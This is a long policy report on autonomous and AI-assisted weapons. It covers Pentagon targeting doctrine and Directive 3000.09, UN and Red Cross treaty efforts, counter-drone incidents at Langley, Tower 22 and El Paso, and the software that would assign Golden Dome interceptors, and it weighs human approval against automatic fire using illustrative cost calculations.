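In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes the document, which is unclassified but not public. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems, while in future ones "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

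This would move attacks as well as defence from semi-automatic mode to supervised autonomy, and possibly beyond. The passage appears in a chapter about the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the laws of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's software as AI.

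On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. By early December the Pentagon had not published a revised directive, so there was no public evidence of what a new version would change.

A new version may exist but remain unpublished, like the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, which suggests looser rules, but it also calls for systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Supervised autonomy would satisfy that definition without a human check before each shot. In late September the Pentagon issued a memo to speed up approvals of counter-drone equipment,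 but it did not change the rules for using that equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

Analysts also disagree about what a revision should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly include software that selects targets and commands other weapons, because people still tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile that delivers the strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. The difference is small for Patriot and Aegis, since the computer that picks the target is plainly part of the weapon system. It matters more for networked defence, where one program might direct launchers from several manufacturers and each launcher only carries out commands. If the rule covered only the launchers, officials could class each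 as semi-autonomous and never review the program that selects the targets.

Congress may write the senior review and the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement into law, under a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang links the recent interest in Congress to unease about the administration's policies. The Pentagon also had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic that year over fully autonomous weapons.

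A repository of failures and near misses may be the most useful provision for missile defence, because accident counts leave out the errors that crews catch in time. However, the Senate's plan relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate has not voted on its version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As of mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass the compromise by January 3, 2027, both bills expire.

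### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict all others. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limiting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armed forces use these weapons. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

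The ICRC does not propose a ban on missile defence, but its limits would affect some systems more than others:

| Limit | Phalanx on a ship alone at sea | Iron Dome over a town | Aegis near an air route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is a military object | Yes, if it is a missile | Yes, if it is a rocket | Uncertain, since it may be an airliner |
| Short duration and small area | Seconds of fire within about 1.5 km | Longer during a barrage, over a wider area | Many tens of kilometres |
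| No civilians present | Usually | No, because the system protects them | No |

A strict rule against automatic fire near civilians would stop Iron Dome from using automatic mode where a missed threat is most likely to kill someone. The ICRC gives the absence of civilians only as an example of a limit, so a treaty could make an exception for a defence that protects the civilians around it. This exception would make sense for defence against unguided rockets, because a computer can predict where they will land, but it would make less sense for Aegis near an air route, where the main danger is to civilians in aircraft.

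Both the ICRC and the Pentagon distinguish between objects and people as targets. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whereas Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to develop them if they pass the senior review. Horowitz stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, although he thinks it would be much harder to show that a machine can lawfully attack individual people than ships or aircraft.

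Limiting weapons to objects does not ensure that they won't kill people. The British Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 had two airmen aboard. Limiting weapons to *uncrewed* objects would protect people much better, but it would also stop a ship from firing automatically at a piloted jet on an attack run, and the system would still have to distinguish a jet from a missile.

Human Rights Watch (2023) also wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. In the meantime, it wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. Its partner, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border control.

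In 2012 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome seem less dangerous to civilians than other autonomous weapons, because they destroy munitions instead of launching attacks. But it doubted that people could supervise them effectively with only seconds to intervene. The accidents described earlier support that doubt, at least about stopping the first mistaken shot. The group's call for transparent reviews would do little about this, because exempt defences never go through the senior review. The Pentagon would also have to publish its reasons for each exemption and the test results it relied on.

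### The UN agrees to draft rules

On November 21, 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

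About 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The chair had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States had instead proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding one, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that cites Newsweek. The compromise kept the two-year deadline but did not require a binding protocol.

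Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the text commits countries only to "develop" or "elaborate" an instrument. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Human Rights Watch criticised the agreement for not setting out the steps needed to adopt new rules, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and noted that 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN committee the month before. Those states cannot impose a mandate in Geneva, where every member state has to agree.

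The conference also left open which weapons the instrument would ban and which it would only regulate. Existing missile defences are unlikely to be the main obstacle, since neither the ICRC nor the United States wants to abolish them. The difficulty will be writing an exception for them that does not also allow weapons with much more freedom to attack.

### What makes a weapon defensive

Interceptors can also support an attack. A Patriot battery at an airfield protects the people there, but it also protects bombers taking off to attack another country. If the battery moves forward with an invading army, it may shoot down aircraft trying to stop the invasion. The exemption for local defence could apply in both cases, because it depends on what the weapon protects and what it fires at, not on who is attacking whom.

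This is mostly reasonable for judging the risk of a false action. The danger to an airliner depends on how well the battery identifies aircraft and how many aircraft fly nearby, whichever side started the war. But an advance can increase that danger by moving the battery to an area where its crew do not know the civilian air routes and its software has never run.

The meaning of defence can stretch much further when a moving vehicle is uncrewed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in the 2023 exemption "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carries supplies and an automatic cannon for self-defence. If it wanders close to enemy tanks, it could fire on them, even with people inside, without the weapon having gone through a senior review.

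A gun with a reach of r that travels a distance d in a straight line passes within range of an area of

πr² + 2rd.

A fixed gun with a range of 5 km covers about 79 km². On a vessel that travels 500 km, the same gun covers about 5,080 km² over the journey, or 65 times as much. Many objects will come within range because the vessel approached them. If the software treats closeness as a sign of attack, the vessel's own movement can lead it to identify these objects as threats and defend itself against them.

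A missed threat also does less harm when the target is uncrewed. If a false action would kill ten people on a friendly boat, and each life is valued at $10 million purely for illustration, F is $100 million. If a missed threat would kill 200 sailors on a warship, M is $2 billion and the threshold F / (F + M) is about 0.05. If a missed threat would destroy only an uncrewed vessel worth $5 million, the threshold is about 0.95. The uncrewed vessel should therefore fire only on much stronger evidence. Yet the directive is more permissive for uncrewed vessels, because it does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. The exemption therefore also covers slow threats that a person would have had time to check.

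Some uncrewed vehicles are worth more than their price, for example if they carry the radar that warns a crewed ship of missiles. Armed forces also have a practical reason to let these vehicles fire by themselves, because an enemy may jam the link to their operators. But jamming that link cuts off human supervision, and the exemption covers only supervised weapons. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly avoids this problem by shutting down when it loses contact.

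A narrower rule would let an exempt weapon fire automatically only at munitions already in flight and on course to hit what it protects. Trophy would qualify, and so would Phalanx when it fires at a missile. Kallenborn's robot dog could automatically shoot down an incoming rocket, but not fire automatically at the tank that launched it. The rule would apply whether a Patriot battery was protecting a base or covering an advance.

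The drawback of this rule is that a bomber can release its missiles from far away, and a ship that waits for them may have to stop ten missiles instead of one aircraft. A person could still approve a shot at the bomber, and would often have time, since aircraft are usually visible to radar for longer than sea-skimming missiles. Drones would be harder to fit into the rule, because they can circle, turn at the last moment and carry either a camera or a bomb.

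## Automatic defence against drones

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 50 m/s, so a defender who detects one 5 km away has about 100 seconds to respond. That is longer than a warship has against a sea-skimming missile, but drones are still difficult to stop because they are small and cheap and can arrive in large numbers. They also fly among birds, balloons, airliners and friendly drones, so a defender can infer much less from a drone's speed and course than from a missile's.

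A large number of drones can still leave an operator too little time to check them all. If each check takes ten seconds, the operator can check only ten drones in 100 seconds.

Cost is another problem. DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026) quotes the head of AeroVironment, which makes counter-drone lasers, as saying that a Patriot missile costs about $4 million and a laser shot about $3. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the $3 excludes the price of the laser itself. Even so, a defender who fires million-dollar missiles at drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars will probably run out of resources before the attacker does.

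### Finding a small drone

A radar's maximum range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, which measures how strongly the target reflects radio waves. If an airliner has a cross-section of 100 m² and a small drone 0.01 m², a ratio of 10,000, a radar that can detect the airliner at 100 km would detect the drone at only 10 km, or less if hills or buildings are in the way. Some birds have a similar cross-section to a small drone. Many drones can be told from birds by the flicker that spinning propellers add to the reflection, but not every radar can detect it.

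Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. They can sometimes identify the drone's model and locate the pilot, but they detect nothing if the drone follows a stored route without transmitting or is controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

Cameras can show a drone's shape and sometimes what it is carrying. They need a clear view, and a camera zoomed in on one object misses everything else.

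Microphones are cheap enough to spread across a country, and Ukraine has put up thousands to listen for Shaheds. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 km, and in that time a Shahed moves about 440 m. Microphones are therefore better for warning people and pointing other sensors than for aiming a gun.

Combining these sensors helps because they fail for different reasons. A bird may look like a drone on radar, but it has no radio link and no motor.

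### Deciding whether it is a threat

American rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position. Like a military transponder, this signal can help confirm that a drone is friendly or civilian. Its absence does not prove that a drone is hostile, because the owner may have built the drone at home or failed to follow the rules.

The pilot's intentions are harder to detect. A homeland security official testified that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the US-Mexico border in the last six months of 2024 (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pete Hegseth's plan to test anti-cartel lasers*). That is about 150 a day. A terrorism researcher told CBS News that the cartels mostly use drones for surveillance and had not used armed ones inside the United States (*Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*). A system that treated each of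 these drones as an attack would almost always be wrong, even if it correctly identified every one as a cartel drone.

### Stopping it

The harm from a false action depends on how the defender stops the drone and what is nearby.

| Method | How it stops a drone | What a false action can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Blocks the pilot's signal or satellite navigation | Crash a friendly drone; disrupt radios and navigation nearby |
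| Guns | Hit it with bullets or exploding shells | Destroy a friendly aircraft; injure people where rounds or wreckage fall |
| Interceptor drones | Ram it or explode beside it | Destroy a friendly drone; drop wreckage |
| Lasers | Heat it until a part fails | Crash a friendly drone; endanger pilots' eyesight or aircraft beyond the target |

Jamming is often the easiest of these to automate, because the operator can switch it off and a brief mistake in open country may do no harm. But it can interfere with everything nearby that uses the same frequencies, so near a busy airport it may be a worse choice than a gun. It also does little against a drone that needs neither a pilot nor satellite navigation.

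An interceptor drone flies more slowly than a missile, so its pilot often has time to look at the target through a camera and steer away. The pilot loses that chance if software controls the final approach and nobody can cancel it.

### Seventeen days over Langley

On the evening of December 6, 2023, staff at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia noticed drones overhead. The base's spokesperson told The War Zone that more came throughout the month, in varying numbers and sizes. The incursions lasted 17 days, according to the local public broadcaster WHRO (2024). Mark Kelly, a retired general, told CBS News that the smallest was a commercial quadcopter and the largest was about the size of a small car.

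The military did not know who was flying the drones. General Glen VanHerck, who then commanded the defence of North American airspace, sent fighters, radar planes and helicopters to find out more. The Air Force also moved some F-22 fighters to another base to protect them, as CBS News reported.

WHRO reports that the base commander could have shot the drones down if he had judged them a threat. The Pentagon said they did not appear to show hostile intent. According to Task & Purpose, a base spokesperson told The War Zone that anything flying in the base's restricted airspace could still endanger other aircraft.

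Commanders at Langley had more than two weeks to act, but they lacked a firm identification of the drones and a safe way to bring them down over a populated area. An automatic gun would have relied on the same information, and its bullets might have fallen on nearby homes. The military's caution was also risky, because the drones may have been gathering intelligence and an armed one could have destroyed parked fighters.

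The rules made it harder for military bases to prepare for drones. A federal law known as section 130i lets the Pentagon take down drones that threaten certain sites, such as those involved in nuclear deterrence or missile defence. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on the subject, some of which contradicted each other. Officials had to buy and test counter-drone equipment before they could apply for permission to use it, and a large share of bases had no such permission. Every base still had the right to defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, but a drone used only for surveillance may not meet either condition.

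In December 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, replaced about ten older memos with a single counter-drone policy. Its fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says commanders have discretion to defend their airspace against every kind of drone threat. General Gregory Guillot, VanHerck's successor, told CBS News (2025) that the military was also preparing mobile counter-drone kits that it could rush to a base along with the authority to use them.

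### Four minutes at Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone struck the living quarters of Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, two officials told The New York Times that, according to preliminary findings, the base's defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one returning at the same time (*Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*).

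The Army's investigation does not support that explanation. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the heavily redacted report, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 4:00 a.m. | Tower 22 receives a warning that militias have discussed a drone attack |
| 5:30 | The watch team follows an American drone as it finishes its flight |
| 5:31 | Radar shows an unknown object approaching from the south |
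| 5:35 | The drone explodes in the living quarters |

Investigators found that nobody had assessed the unknown object as a threat. Members of the team said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The American drone did contribute to the failure, because the team and a powerful camera were following it instead of looking south. Better friendly identification would fix the problem of mistaking an enemy drone for a friendly one, but it might do little to prevent a friendly drone from distracting the team.

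The team was tired from long night shifts, and its members did not feel fully able to make important decisions because their leader was enlisted, not an officer. The base's radars could not tell whether an object was a drone. Four months earlier, Army commanders had refused requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down. They had only one such system available, and troops in the United States needed it for training.

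The base had only electronic defences against drones, so automatic fire could not have saved it. Automatic jamming might have crashed the American drone as it landed.

An automatic alarm would have been more useful. About 350 people were at the base, most of them asleep, and four minutes would have given many of them time to reach a bunker. A false alarm that took up ten minutes of each person's time would waste about 58 hours in total, which is little compared with the harm the drone did. But if the radar could not distinguish birds from drones, the alarm might sound several times a night, and soldiers would soon ignore it. They would be more likely to trust an alarm for objects on a steady course towards the base, particularly if a camera automatically turned towards those objects.

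The Army's remedies mostly concerned personnel. It cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and provided more training. The missing equipment was at least as important, because a rested crew would have been more likely to notice the object but would still have had only jammers to stop it.

### Automatic aiming and automatic firing

Descriptions of "autonomous" counter-drone weapons often combine automatic aiming, in which software keeps a weapon pointed at a target, with automatic firing, in which the software also decides to shoot. A gun that aims automatically can still be semi-automatic overall if a person has to approve each target.

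| System | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| MADIS, US Marine vehicles | Detects and tracks drones | Operates the jammer, missiles and gun |
| AMP-HEL, US Army laser | Tracks the target and can block a shot | Fires |
| SMASH, a rifle sight the US Army has bought | Tracks the drone and releases the bullet when the aim is right | Selects the drone and holds the trigger |
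| Sky Sentinel, Ukrainian gun turret | Finds, tracks and aims at drones, and reportedly fires | Reportedly very little |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones with automatic guidance | Steer the final approach | Launches the interceptor and selects the target |

MADIS carries radar, cameras, a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. It can track drones much faster than a person can. In March 2025 the company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give it "greater autonomy" and a small drone that hunts other drones. Neither the faster tracking nor the contract is evidence that MADIS fires without approval.

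Automatic firing can be limited to timing the shot. With the SMASH sight, the soldier chooses a target and pulls the trigger, and the software then picks the moment to fire. The soldier can prevent the shot by letting go of the trigger.

Sky Sentinel seems to be more automated than other Ukrainian turrets, in which the software aims and a person gives the order to fire. Its developers say that it needs almost no human involvement, which may mean that it fires by itself or only that an operator presses a button at the end. It reportedly shot down several Shaheds in trials in 2025. Ukraine has an unusually good reason to accept some risk from automatic guns, because Shaheds attack its cities on many nights and few civilian aircraft are in the air.

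Most Ukrainian interceptor drones still have a pilot. Radar operators direct the pilot towards a Shahed, and on some models the software takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or a poor video link could make the pilot miss. This automates the part of the task that people do worst and leaves the choice of target to the pilot.

Better aiming makes a wrong choice of target more harmful, though no more likely. If automatic aiming raises a gun's chance of hitting from 20 to 80 per cent, an operator who mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone is four times as likely to hit it. Armies that add automatic aiming therefore have a reason to improve identification at the same time.

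### Lasers near El Paso

On February 11, 2026, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered the airspace around El Paso, Texas, closed for ten days. The order banned flights below 17,999 feet within ten nautical miles of the airport, but the FAA lifted it after 7 hours and 24 minutes, according to Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026). Kim and colleagues report that airlines cancelled 14 flights.

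Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the closure on an incursion by cartel drones and said the threat had been neutralised. People familiar with the dispute told Kim and colleagues that the Pentagon had wanted to test a laser before meeting the FAA to discuss its safety. CBS News' sources said Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, had already fired the laser that week and hit at least one party balloon. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) later reported that the shot had hit nothing.

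The balloon account is more likely, because several outlets reported it and the earliest stories appeared before the details were known. No report says that the laser hit or damaged an airliner. The flights stopped because the FAA did not trust that the agencies using the laser would keep aircraft safe.

About two weeks later, soldiers shot down a small CBP drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, roughly 50 miles southeast of El Paso. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said that no commercial aircraft had been nearby. The FAA extended restrictions in the area until June, but commercial flights continued.

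There is no evidence that either laser was in automatic mode. People seem to have made both mistakes, and simple checks might have prevented them. CBP had launched its drone without telling the military task force on the border, so a shared list of flights would have shown that it was friendly. An operator could also compare an object's movement with the wind, since a balloon can only drift.

The laser costs almost nothing to fire, and the balloon was worth a few dollars. Most of the harm came from the grounded flights. An estimate of F that included only ammunition and the object destroyed would have left out nearly all of the harm.

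### A machine that refuses to fire

The two incidents led the Army and the FAA to test the AMP-HEL laser in New Mexico on March 7 and 8. An operator fires the laser, but the system blocks the shot if it detects the position signal that airliners broadcast. During the test, the system shut down unexpectedly because an aircraft flying to Albuquerque was within one degree of the laser's line of sight. The laser was not firing and could not have reached the aircraft.

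Testers also aimed the laser at the body of a retired Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds at its maximum effective range, and officials said it caused no structural damage. This is weak evidence about damage to an aircraft much closer to the laser, where the beam would be more intense. A test on a parked fuselage also cannot show what the beam might do to a pilot's eyes. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had not released the test documents.

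In April, the FAA (2026) said that these counter-drone lasers did not pose an undue risk to passenger aircraft. The FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement but did not give reporters a copy, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

Automatically blocking the laser is a good use of automation, because it could save an airliner, and a needless block only delays a shot. However, the block cannot protect aircraft that do not broadcast the signal, including many small drones and some military flights. The signal also carries no proof of who sent it, so an attacker could imitate an airliner to make the laser shut down. The operator therefore needs a way to override the block, which brings back the risk of a mistaken shot.

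The military later used a laser against suspected hostile drones in the Rio Grande Valley. It brought down three on August 25 and 26, 2026, and 11 in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The military says drone activity there fell by about 75 per cent over the same period. The fall may be real, but two weeks is a short time, and smugglers could have moved their flights to another part of the border.

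### The case for acting first

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the US Army's space and missile defence command, told an audience in Alabama in August 2025 that future defences would have to stop drones and missiles without involving a person. He wanted a system to identify a threat and automatically choose an interceptor or another way to defeat it. He argued that this was necessary because drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences and enemies were giving their drones more autonomy.

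Gainey put accurate identification before action, although Defense One's headline was that defences should "act first, ask later". He also said that additional sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than autonomy alone.

His argument about numbers is correct. Let s be the share of approaching objects that operators have time to review. In semi-automatic mode the weapon does not fire at the rest, so it misses every hostile drone among them but also spares every friendly one. If every shot succeeds and operators never reject a hostile drone, the value of approval for each object is

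V = (1 − p)·F·[1 − s(1 − r)] − p·M·(1 − s).

Suppose that operators can review ten objects before they arrive, that 95 per cent of objects are hostile (p = 0.95), and that operators catch half of the friendly ones they review (r = 0.5). If a false action and a missed threat do equal harm, requiring approval is worthwhile for attacks of up to ten objects and harmful for larger ones. If a false action does ten times as much harm as a missed threat, the limit rises to 15. Automatic mode is therefore more useful as a setting for large attacks than as a permanent one.

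Operators can also approve firing on drones a group at a time. If 40 drones arrive in four groups of ten and each group takes ten seconds to check, one person can approve firing on all of them in 40 seconds. The danger is that a group may include a friendly drone or an aircraft, but that is easier to rule out over empty desert than near a town.

Missed threats also cause harm. DefenseScoop reports that an Iranian drone killed six American service members at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has cited soldiers asleep on a base as an example of people automatic defences should protect.

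The main objection is that Gainey's condition, accurate identification, is the hardest part of the task. The balloon, the CBP drone and the supposed birds at Tower 22 were all identification failures, and faster firing would not have corrected any of them. Defense One notes that a gun on a ship in open water is less likely to hit a bystander than a gun on land, which limits the comparison with Phalanx that defenders of automatic fire often make. Software that identifies drones well at one site may also do badly at another with different birds, buildings and air traffic. If hundreds of bases use the same software, one blind spot could cause the same failure at all of them.

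### Treating delay as a risk

On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review requests must treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also directs commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the equipment.

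- An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American counter-drone work.
- If an official does not answer within 30 days, the person who made the request must tell Hegseth's office.
- Officials should issue temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.
- Lawyers should usually finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
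- Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. These include the rules for activities under section 130i, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A base may receive a jammer sooner, but the memo gives its commander no new permission to switch it on and does not authorise automatic fire.

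A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, mainly changed which legal office handles reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

Counting delay as a risk is sensible. A base that waits a year for equipment may miss threats during that year, and the refusal of Tower 22's requests shows how serious the result can be. But the memo requires officials to explain refusals, but not approvals. This gives an unsure official a reason to approve, because a refusal creates paperwork with their name on it, while the harm from a bad approval may appear much later and at another base.

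As the equipment spreads, federal agencies agreed in November to protect civilians when countering unauthorised drones, Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. Their success will depend partly on how officials share approvals. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to reuse earlier test results for commanders who face the same threat, but the harm from a false action depends on the surroundings as well as the threat. A laser that is safe on a desert range may not be safe beside an airport, so reviewers should treat a move between the two as a material change.

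## Golden Dome and the dispute over AI in missile defence

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield for all of the United States. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, originally as "Iron Dome for America", to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country. Satellites and radars would track the missiles, and interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit would try to destroy them. The Pentagon has not published the design.

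Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome mostly rely on their own radars and launchers. Golden Dome's commanders want an "any sensor, best shooter" system, as Lieutenant General John Rafferty put it in Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. A satellite might detect a missile, a radar in one state track it and a launcher in another fire at it. This gives defenders more chances to hit each missile, but sharing software raises the risk that several parts of the system will fail together.

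### Hitting a missile while it climbs

The most contested part of the plan is a weapon that would wait in low orbit and ram a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes after launch. The missile is easy to detect then because its engines are burning brightly, and it is still in one piece. Later it can release several warheads along with decoys such as balloons. With no air in space to slow the lighter objects, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead, so defenders may have to shoot at both.

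An orbital interceptor has to be nearby when the missile takes off. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes each time it passes, so most of the interceptors are out of reach at any given moment. Scientific American cites an analysis by defence budget specialist Todd Harrison, which found that about 1,900 would be needed to keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated about 7,800 for a more demanding scenario. It put the cost of the orbital interceptors at $743 billion over 20 years, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*.

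A human check would raise these numbers. If an interceptor travels at speed u, has t seconds left after detection and decision, and starts at a height h above the missile, it can reach missiles within a horizontal distance of

√((u·t)² − h²).

Suppose that u is 6 km/s, h is 300 km, detection and tracking take 40 seconds, and the interceptor must hit the missile within 180 seconds of launch. The interceptor then has 140 seconds to fly and can reach about 785 km. A 20-second human check reduces this to about 655 km. Because the area within reach is proportional to the square of this distance, maintaining the same coverage would take 44 per cent more satellites. If costs rose in proportion, the CBO's figure would grow by about $325 billion.

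A government could therefore make time for some human checks by adding satellites, without missing more threats, but only up to a point. If the deadline were 90 seconds after launch, this interceptor would have 50 seconds and could travel 300 km, so it would reach the missile only from directly overhead. There would then be no time for a check, however many satellites were added. The calculation ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, which would further reduce the distance it could cover.

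### Three missiles and four interceptors

When several missiles take off together, the software has to decide which interceptor takes which missile. Each interceptor can be used once, and its chance of a hit depends on where it is. Suppose that four interceptors have these chances against three missiles:

| Interceptor | Missile 1 | Missile 2 | Missile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | Out of reach |
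| B | 80% | 30% | Out of reach |
| C | Out of reach | 70% | 60% |
| D | Out of reach | Out of reach | 50% |

If each interceptor takes the missile it is most likely to hit, A and B both go for missile 1, C for missile 2 and D for missile 3. The expected number of missiles destroyed is

(1 − 0.1 × 0.2) + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.18.

A better plan sends A to missile 2, B to missile 1, and both C and D to missile 3:

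0.8 + 0.8 + (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 2.4.

The chance of stopping all three missiles rises from 34 to 51 per cent. To achieve this, A has to give up its best target, so the interceptors need a common plan.

There are only eight possible plans here if every interceptor fires. With 20 interceptors that can each reach three missiles, there are almost 3.5 billion. Software can find a good plan without listing them all, but a person could not confirm within seconds that it was the best.

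A person might still notice that an object on the list is not a missile. Suppose missile 3 is a rocket carrying a satellite. If the software has this information, it can send A and C to missile 2 and B to missile 1, and destroy 1.74 of the two real missiles on average. Otherwise, it will probably destroy the satellite rocket, and will destroy only 1.6 of the real missiles on average.

Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that in a large attack, the software would face hundreds of launches and would also have to decide which missiles to leave for ground-based interceptors. They conclude that there would be no time for a human to decide on each shot.

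### The programme in late 2026

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, plans to build it in two stages. The first, due in 2028, should defend against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation" attacks, which are surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Defense Daily suggests the 2028 version could consist largely of the existing interceptors in Alaska, with Patriot and other batteries added around important sites.

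The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. The Space Force has promised up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies, which must pass four stages of testing, from components on the ground to an interceptor that works with the rest of Golden Dome. In August, Guetlein had not seen the results of the first stage but expected every company to continue, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. But on November 30, Bloomberg reported that officials had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing the software to control the armed satellites, because their early results were not good enough. Officials also dropped two companies from the group working on the hardware, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*.

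The command network is further along. After a test in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a system had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" incoming drones and cruise missiles (NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026)). The word "autonomously" could mean that nobody approved the shots, or only that software passed data between the sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the first two large tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials have released few details, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the network identifies threats.

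Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. The criticism is a little harsh, since nine companies are developing the command network. But a test showing that data reaches a launcher on time does not settle when the launcher should fire.

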